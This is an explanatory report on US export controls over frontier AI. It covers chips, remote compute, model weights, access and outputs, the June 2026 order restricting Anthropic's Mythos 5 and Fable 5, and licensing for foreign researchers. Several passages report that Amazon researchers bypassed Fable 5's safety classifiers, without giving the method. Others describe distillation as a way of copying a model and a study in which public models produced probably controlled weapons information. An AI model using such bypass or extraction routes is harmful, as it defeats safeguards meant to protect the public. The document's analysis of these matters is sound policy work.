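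The export rules give the NSA only limited help. They cover technology for developing products that defeat encryption, so the companies might need a licence to show an unpublished attack to some foreign employees. But if the companies published the mathematics, section 734.7 would normally exempt it. Officials could not easily classify the work either, unless the government had paid for it or otherwise controlled it. For now, officials depend largely on the companies' willingness to keep the findings secret, much as the NSA depended on academic cryptographers after 1981.

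## Which parts of frontier AI do export rules cover?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have no single entry for artificial intelligence. A laboratory that wants to share its work with foreigners has to consider each part separately: the chips (which face the strictest rules), the code that runs on them, the engineers' know-how, the model's weights (the numbers set during training), access to the finished model, and its answers.

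| Part | Main rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Listed by computing power | Licence needed for China, some other countries, and Chinese-owned companies anywhere |
| Remote use of chips | Rule of 19 November 2026 | Licence needed to supply foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies |
| Source code | Controlled if it fits a listed entry | Usually no licence for training code |
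| Unpublished training know-how | Controlled if "required" for a listed item | Usually no licence |
| Model weights | Entry 4E091, removed in November 2026 | Usually no licence |
| Access to a model | BIS opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 | Usually no licence, though the government has disputed this |
| Outputs | Same test as know-how | Licence needed if a particular answer is controlled technology |

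Even an unlisted item may need a licence if it is going to an embargoed country, an organisation on the Entity List or a weapons programme.

### Chips and rented computing power

BIS measures a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest category starts at 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance relative to their area.

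The licence requirement depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going. A company in Ireland whose parent is in Shanghai has needed a licence since November 2023. The announced end of the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about this requirement, but BIS confirmed it on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

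Some sales to China have become easier. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), the agency judges applications for certain chips case by case. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen remote users, and BIS requires a list of any who are based in China, Russia or six other places.

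Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent one in another country. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that such rentals could increase the computing power available to China by at least 60 per cent in 2026.

The November rule closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Being aware that this is very likely counts as knowing. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between linked data centres, because BIS counts those together, as Morrison Foerster explain.

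The limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, which is typical of large training runs, these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount BIS once used to define the most advanced models. Smaller projects could continue. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, on about 2,000 chips as powerful as the H100. With 760 chips, the same training would have taken about five months instead of two.

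BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people. It also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Data centres that already rent more than the limit to the restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

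The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips themselves rather than declaring that renting out a computer is an export. If a foreign data centre starts renting to restricted companies after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, which needs its own licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable".

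The rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because chips delivered there are never exported. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the rule narrows BIS's long-standing exemption for remote computing.

Computing power is easier to control than ideas. Only a few companies make the best chips, and officials can count the chips. Ten laboratories can use the same training method at once, but they would have to share the capacity of a single chip. A data centre can also withdraw a customer's access to computing power, which is impossible with a method that engineers already know, although the customer keeps any model already trained.

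The November rule also avoids some of the difficulty with foreign co-developers, because it depends on where a company is based. A Chinese citizen working for a French company can use the company's rented chips. But under the deemed export rule, her citizenship could prevent an American colleague from showing her a controlled file.

However, better training methods can partly replace computing power. If a laboratory learns to train an equally good model with half the operations, 12 million TPP becomes twice as useful to it.

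### Source code and training know-how

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls most technology through its connection to a listed product. The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces the basic rule, which covers technology "required" for the development, production or use of an item on the control list. BIS defines "required" technology as only the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance or function. A circuit design that raises a chip above the limit of 4,800 meets that test, but an electronics textbook does not, even if nobody could design the chip without knowing what is in it.

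No current entry covers general-purpose AI models, so the know-how for training them is usually not tied to a listed product. A secret method for choosing data or keeping a training run stable normally falls into the residual class EAR99, even if the company considers the method its most valuable asset. The company can explain the method to most foreign partners, including many in China, without a licence. Trade-secret law and employment contracts may forbid an employee to disclose it, but they protect the company's interests rather than national security.

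The government could write a broader rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress defined technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, whereas the regulations control what is "required". BIS could also list a training method directly, but it would have to describe the method well enough for companies to recognise it, which might reveal something useful to rivals.

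Source code may need an export licence if it performs controlled encryption or helps engineers design certain advanced chips, but most code for training AI models does neither. The temporary control on satellite-image software has expired.

### Model weights and entry 4E091

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list for the first time. A rival that obtains a model's weights can run the model without paying for its training. It can also remove the safeguards or train the model further for its own purposes.

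The new entry, 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers commonly estimate this number by multiplying the model's weights by the tokens (small pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training therefore took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion), a little over a third of the threshold.

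Llama would have been exempt even above the threshold, because Meta publishes its weights and BIS excluded all open-weight models. BIS also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in withholding a model if foreigners can download a better one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

Exporters would have needed a licence to send controlled weights almost anywhere. An exception would have let them share the weights with companies based in certain allied countries, if the recipient stored them securely and outside countries under an arms embargo.

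The control also reached models made abroad. If a Brazilian company trained a large enough closed model on American chips in Brazil, the model's weights would have come under American law, as would any later fine-tuned or compressed versions. BIS told cloud providers that a request from a company outside the allied group to train such a model was a warning sign, and that they should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

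A threshold based on training operations is easy to define but measures capability only roughly. A better training method can produce a stronger model with fewer operations, and a small model can learn from the answers of a large one. A developer can also improve a model's answers by running it longer on each question, without adding training operations.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to begin, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, but entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The rule of 19 November 2026 formally revoked the worldwide licence requirement and other changes made by the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster confirms that BIS also removed 4E091 but kept some of the provisions on chips.

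Model weights now have no entry of their own. Most of them probably fall under EAR99, although a specialised model might fit another entry. A company can therefore send unpublished weights to many foreign partners without a licence, however much computing power it used to train them.

Lawyers still disagree about whether model weights are technology or software. BIS classified them as technology, as the "E" in 4E091 shows; a software entry would have had a "D". According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. But weights also resemble compiled software, because a computer can run them while a person cannot read them. The difference matters for foreign staff because the deemed export rule does not cover compiled software. It would matter more if BIS restored a control on weights.

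A new control could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the temporary classification 0Y521 to set technical limits that apply to every developer.

### Access without a copy

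Most people who use a frontier model never receive its weights. They send a question to a data centre, which runs the model and returns an answer. BIS's advice on cloud computing suggests that this does not count as exporting the model.

BIS (2009) advised a company that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not send the customer any commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. If the customer produced data on the rented computers and exported it, BIS would not normally regard the provider as the exporter.

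In a second opinion in 2011, BIS decided that a cloud provider did not become a deemed exporter by employing foreign IT staff to maintain its service. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the two opinions left most of the responsibility for compliance with the customer.

The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned programs that customers use online without downloading them. The agency reasoned that a foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so the software never leaves the server. Foreign governments could therefore use some controlled encryption software online without the licence they would have needed to download it. DeButts (2014), a trade lawyer, thought the opinion completed BIS's guidance for companies that sell software as an online service.

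The exemption has limits. A provider may be exporting technology if it gives customers unpublished manuals or technical advice. Some services load part of their software onto the user's computer to make it run faster, which the National Law Review describes as a transmission subject to the EAR. An American company may need a licence if it knows that its service will directly help someone develop missiles or chemical or biological weapons.

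Similar reasoning applies to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, which a compiler produces from the source code programmers write. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines a deemed export as the release of technology or source code, "but not object code". A foreign accountant in Chicago can use a program without learning how to write it, but she might learn that from the source code. Sending object code abroad is still an export.

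A foreigner who uses an AI model remotely receives even less than the accountant, since she does not get a copy of the program. But she may be able to extract some of the model's abilities by asking it many thousands of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The government could therefore argue that access to the model amounts to a release of its technology.

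Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet BIS still excludes object code from the deemed export rule. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. These are good arguments about the present rules, though distillation may be a more practical way to copy a valuable product than reconstructing its source code. Limiting suspicious bulk queries would address distillation more directly than banning foreign users.

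In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order claiming that access to two Anthropic models was an export, but it withdrew the order after eighteen days. It has not issued a general rule that covers access to AI models.

The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority to require a licence for remote access itself. According to a Congressional Research Service summary on Congress Docket, it would cover a foreign person who uses an item through a network from a different location. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that, before requiring a licence, the government would have to determine that the use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

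The Act could therefore apply to chips in American data centres, unlike the November rule. It could also affect access to AI models, according to IAPS, although the Senate version includes changes meant to avoid burdening low-risk software services.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending in late June, when an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), called remote access a dangerous loophole. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

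Mayer Brown argues that the bill reflects a belief in Congress that BIS needs more authority to control remote access. That is plausible, but lawmakers sometimes write a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have. The bill has also passed only the House, so it is weak evidence of how a court would interpret existing law.

### When an answer is controlled technology

A model's answer may need a licence even if access to the model does not. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export rules define technology by what the information is for, regardless of who or what produced it. An engineer generally needs a licence to email a Chinese factory unpublished settings for making the most advanced transistors. By this argument, an AI company also needs one if its model works out those settings and sends them to the factory.

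The Law Reform Institute, a research organisation, tested whether public models could produce information controlled under the State Department's rules for weapons, which also define technical data by its purpose. With help from a specialist in those rules, it tested models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one weapons category, though the researchers did not try to get round its safeguards. They did not build anything to check that the information was correct, so they did not establish how useful it would be.

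According to Just Security's article, the company running the model is probably the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to apply. The company may have some protection under a 2009 opinion in which BIS treated cloud customers as responsible for exporting the data they produce. But a customer of an ordinary cloud service supplies both the program and the data, while an AI company supplies a model that can add technical knowledge of its own. BIS has not explained whether it would treat AI companies like cloud providers.

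The argument applies to only some answers. The information must be "required" for a listed product, so a general explanation of how radar works would not qualify. Public information is also exempt, and much of the information in models comes from public sources. However, a model may combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and sending those instructions to one user does not make them public.

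Coverage can also depend on the recipient. BIS controls technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences, but exempts information shared with the people responsible for fixing a vulnerability. An explanation of how to exploit a flaw could therefore be exempt if sent to the software's maker but controlled if sent to another foreign user.

An AI company would struggle to decide during a conversation whether export rules allow an answer. Specialists may need hours to classify a technical document, and they have to know who will receive it. A user can lie about her citizenship or hide her location. If the company refused every question that might lead to a controlled answer, it would also turn away many legitimate engineers, some of whom could ask a Chinese model instead.

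The possibility that a model will reveal controlled information does not clearly justify restricting the whole model. An engineer who knows how to design a missile does not need a licence every time he speaks to a foreigner. Similarly, BIS would have a stronger case for restricting specific outputs than for restricting all foreign access, because it could identify the listed product and the information disclosed.

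## What happened when the United States restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could receive its two newest AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the United States had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The order came three days after the models' release and lasted eighteen days.

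### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work.

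Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' frontier models. Anthropic and senior officials then held a series of tense calls.

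Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday in an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic would need a licence to send either model abroad, to transfer it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States, including its own employees. The requirement would last until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent another letter. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges if the company disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

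That night Anthropic announced that it was cutting off both models for every customer in the world. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence but not Fable 5, the version made safer for the public.

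On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before offering Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad.

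### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An IP address may show roughly where a customer is, but not their citizenship. Even a passport check would have wrongly excluded foreigners with green cards. Many people also use Anthropic's models through another company's software, and Anthropic may not know who they are.

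Blocking access from foreign countries would have been easier, but it would not have satisfied an order that also covered foreigners in the United States. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It drew more attention than a partial block would have, but the threat of prosecution seems enough to explain it.

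The exemption of 26 June avoided the problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. Each organisation knows who its staff are, and their nationality no longer mattered. Approving organisations would not have worked for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. HSF Kramer report that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Anthropic might therefore be able to obey a similar order more selectively.

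The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom had presumably helped develop the models. For two weeks they needed a licence to use Mythos 5, though they still had any knowledge they had gained from working on it.

### The charge of recklessness and Anthropic's reply

An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the bypass as a minor risk and refused to fix it.

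A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said its response had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the privacy association IAPP. HSF Kramer says the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

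Anthropic replied the same evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect, so recalling a model for such a finding would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. Anthropic did support a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

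The two sides also disagreed about the launch. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved it, and that American and British officials had helped test the safeguards beforehand. The think tank CEPA also reports that both governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Officials may have approved the launch and then changed their minds when they heard about Amazon's finding. If so, "recklessness" describes the launch poorly, though it might still describe the company's later behavior.

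The seriousness of the bypass is harder to judge. An official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's finding, according to We Got This Covered, which cites Politico, but the agency may have confirmed only that the bypass worked. When Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, made by a Chinese company. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

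These results are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about what a more skilled attacker might have obtained from Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the order.

Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which may have been another reason for the restrictions. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it in their talks about the bypass. If true, it would help explain why officials chose an export control, since an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one.

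In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are compatible if officials were more worried about the underlying model's abilities than about Amazon's finding.

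### The emerging-technology ground

Lutnick's letter relied partly on Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress's example of an interim control, informing a person that an export needs a licence, fits an is-informed letter well.

However, the power applies to technologies the government has identified through the section's process of interagency review and public comment. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had followed that process. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

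Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required. He explained that BIS consults other departments about licence applications but does not necessarily do so about is-informed letters. This reasonably describes how BIS handles such letters, but it does not fully answer the question, because the Section 1758 process is for deciding which technologies count as emerging, and a government could complete it without sending a letter.

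If Commerce must finish that process before it imposes an interim control, Section 1758 is of little use in an emergency, because public comment usually takes months. If Commerce can impose the control first, it can restrict a new technology within days, but with much less scrutiny than Congress seems to have intended.

Commerce also had to show that the models were "technology". Mayer Brown says the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Legally, technology has to relate to some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify one. The regulations list "models" among the forms technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996.

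Fable 5 was also a finished product on general sale, and Section 1758 allows but does not oblige Commerce to require licences for those.

### The military-intelligence ground

The letter also cited section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which restricts exports that would support the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach one of those services. Such a letter might stop a sale of radio receivers to a third-country trading firm that officials suspect of buying for Russian military intelligence.

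The June order instead covered every foreign person, from a programmer in Canada to a hospital in Japan. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds, regardless of use, "without precedent". The Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

The government's best answer is that a ban on Chinese and Russian customers alone would be easy to evade, because an intelligence officer could open an account in another country under a false name. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported offensive abilities give the government a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence services. But the officer could just as easily pretend to be American, and similar reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any powerful online tool. The risk of false names is also a weak reason to restrict Anthropic's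 own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew.

### Does access "release" a model?

Whichever legal ground Commerce relied on, it also needed an export to regulate. Mayer Brown read the letter as treating remote access to a model as a release of technology, contrary to three earlier BIS opinions on cloud computing. According to the Harvard Law Review, if remote access was not a release, Commerce lacked authority over foreign users inside the United States. The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights.

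The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that individual answers are controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models themselves.

Sanctions law would have suited an online service better in one respect, since the Treasury already uses it to ban Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the main sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. Export law let the government act faster, even though its definitions did not fit the models well.

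Anthropic could have argued that ordinary online use was not an export, kept Fable 5 running and waited for the government to take it to court. If a judge had disagreed, the company and its managers might have faced serious penalties. An order with a doubtful legal basis can therefore work for a few weeks, because defying it is so risky for the company.

### The case for acting quickly

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and almost any human expert. Officials had just heard that someone could bypass some of the safeguards on a public product with the same underlying model. If the danger was real and they waited for a careful evaluation, a hostile government might have broken into important systems first. They could lift the order if the danger was small, as they did. It was reasonable to act before the evaluation, although Anthropic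 and its customers bore most of the burden.

The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training on its answers. The rival would keep what it had copied after access ended, and each extra day of access would give it more material, so this is a good reason to restrict a model early. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted abilities from its models this way.

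But the way the dispute ended suggests that distillation was not the main concern. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of the announced changes specifically addressed copying, though the company may have had reasons to keep such measures private.

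The official who spoke to Axios gave a different reason for delay, saying the government needed time to protect its own systems. A few weeks can help people who are repairing software, even if no rival laboratory falls further behind. But the shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it for defence, including some in allied countries, so the order may have slowed some of the repairs it was meant to allow time for.

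### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled it would seek an injunction in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had exceeded its powers under export and sanctions law, and that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform". That harm may have been hard to prove, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it.

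Legion also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. The case would have been difficult in any event, because ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review. A company that sues generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The firm represented Legion, and Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question the court never decided.

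Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and probably got its models back sooner than a lawsuit would have allowed. But the government's interpretation of the law remains untested in court, so Commerce could use it again.

### Restricting a model after its release

Commerce could restrict Fable 5 even after its launch because customers had used the model only on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. The company could therefore withdraw it within hours. If Anthropic had published the weights, people would have kept their copies and the order would have achieved very little. Even with a hosted model, users keep the answers they have received.

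Acting after the launch was also more disruptive. Foreign buyers learned that they could lose an American model overnight, just as the administration was promoting exports of American AI. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said the order showed that the export programme's strategy was "no longer relevant" to government decision makers. If officials had raised the problem before 9 June, Anthropic could have changed the safeguards without taking anything away from customers.

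An executive order of 2 June had already set up a framework for such early reviews. Developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, and officials can help choose trusted partners to receive it first. The framework is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. But Anthropic had taken part in testing before the launch, so companies cannot be sure that cooperation will protect them.

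The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI agreed but said such reviews were not sustainable. A request avoids the legal difficulties of an export order, but a company that has just seen the government restrict Anthropic's models may find it hard to refuse.

Anthropic has started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale could have narrowed the argument in June. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored very low for added capability, and officials who disagreed could have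 said which score they thought was wrong.

The executive order gave agencies until August to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

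The November 2026 BIS rule on remote access covers chips and servers, not models. A company preparing to release a model as capable as Mythos 5 therefore cannot learn from any published export rule which abilities or safeguard failures would lead to an order, or how to get the order lifted.

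## How do the rules treat foreign researchers inside American labs?

Most foreign researchers at American AI companies need no licence for most of their work. They normally need one only when the technology is listed and their nationality is restricted. For two weeks in June 2026, however, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use either of the company's newest models.

### When an employer needs a licence

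The employer first checks whether the researcher is a "foreign person". Green-card holders and refugees are not, so a researcher who needs a licence stops needing one when she gets her green card.

For everyone else, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of Britain counts as British. So does someone born in China who later took British citizenship. If a person's status is uncertain, the employer can ask BIS to decide which country the person has stronger ties to.

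The State Department's rules for weapons are stricter. Boston College tells its staff that these rules count a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. The Commerce Department therefore treats a British physicist who was once a Chinese citizen as British, while the State Department treats the same physicist as both British and Chinese.

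The employer then classifies the technology or source code. If the employer could send that material to the researcher's country without a licence, it can also show her the material without one. The employer therefore needs no licence to share most unpublished know-how for training AI models, even with a Chinese citizen.

According to the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, an employer petitioning for certain work visas must certify whether it will need a licence to release controlled technology to the foreign researcher it wants to hire.

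Some listed technology is open to foreign staff too. When BIS restricted advanced chip technology in October 2022, it left deemed exports out of the new licence requirements. American companies could therefore show the technology to Chinese citizens working in the United States without a licence, but needed one to send it to China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) reports that officials thought the benefits of foreign talent outweighed the risk that some Chinese employees would unlawfully pass the technology to China. When BIS asked the public about the exemption a year later, most comments supported it on the grounds that licensing would make recruitment harder, remove experienced employees and disrupt long projects.

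The auditors did not challenge that decision, but they objected that BIS relied on companies to guard the technology and had no programme for checking whether their safeguards worked. BIS replied that a company has its own reasons to be careful, since a leak could ruin its business or lead to prosecution. That is true of a company's most valuable secrets, but it may care less about a technology that matters more to an army than to its competitors. In August 2024 BIS accepted the recommendation to do more and said it was planning further outreach to the companies.

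### What goes into an application

Each application covers one person. If a company names several people, BIS returns the form without considering it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) list what the company must send:

- copies of the person's passport, visa and work permit;
- a letter identifying the technology by its code on the control list, and explaining where and how she will use it;
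- a CV covering her education, jobs, research, publications and any military service, with an explanation of every gap;
- the company's plan for keeping the technology from people who have no permission to see it.

The company must also state briefly in the letter whether comparable technology is available abroad and what the company expects to gain from the researcher, such as a better product or a new process. Describing the expected gain is one of the few chances the company has in the procedure to show that she will contribute to the technology as well as receive it. The company may also mention her special skills in an optional part of the CV, but BIS does not promise to give her contribution any weight.

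BIS's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the licence conditions. The employee must promise in writing not to pass the technology on without permission. Each year the company reports any change in her job or immigration status. The licence is valid only while her visa and work permit remain valid.

Until BIS decides, the company must keep her away from the controlled work. A manufacturer with other tasks to give her may be able to tolerate the wait, but an AI laboratory that hired her to solve a particular problem may have solved it without her, or given up, by the time the licence arrives.

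### Approvals and delays

The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes more about licences in general than about licences for foreign staff. According to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, it processed 37,943 applications of all kinds that year, approving 85 per cent, denying 2 per cent and returning 13 per cent without a decision. Applications took 38 days on average.

The process has since slowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handled about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. BIS notes that this is still below the statutory benchmark of 90 days, and that the government shut down for 43 days that year.

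In 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security denied three of 482 licence applications to release technology to Chinese citizens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The separate statistics on the bureau's website for such releases, known as deemed exports, end in 2022.

A denial rate below 1 per cent can make the system look more lenient than it is. CSET observes in its guide to BIS data on China that companies seldom apply for a licence they expect the agency to refuse. An employer can also hire someone else or move the researcher to an unrestricted project, and neither decision appears in the statistics.

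Companies report much longer waits than the official average. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, presents a survey of technology exporters conducted between January and March 2026. The survey received 31 substantive responses, about two-thirds from the semiconductor industry. Of those who answered the question about review times, 56 per cent reported an average of more than 180 days. Some respondents complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports.

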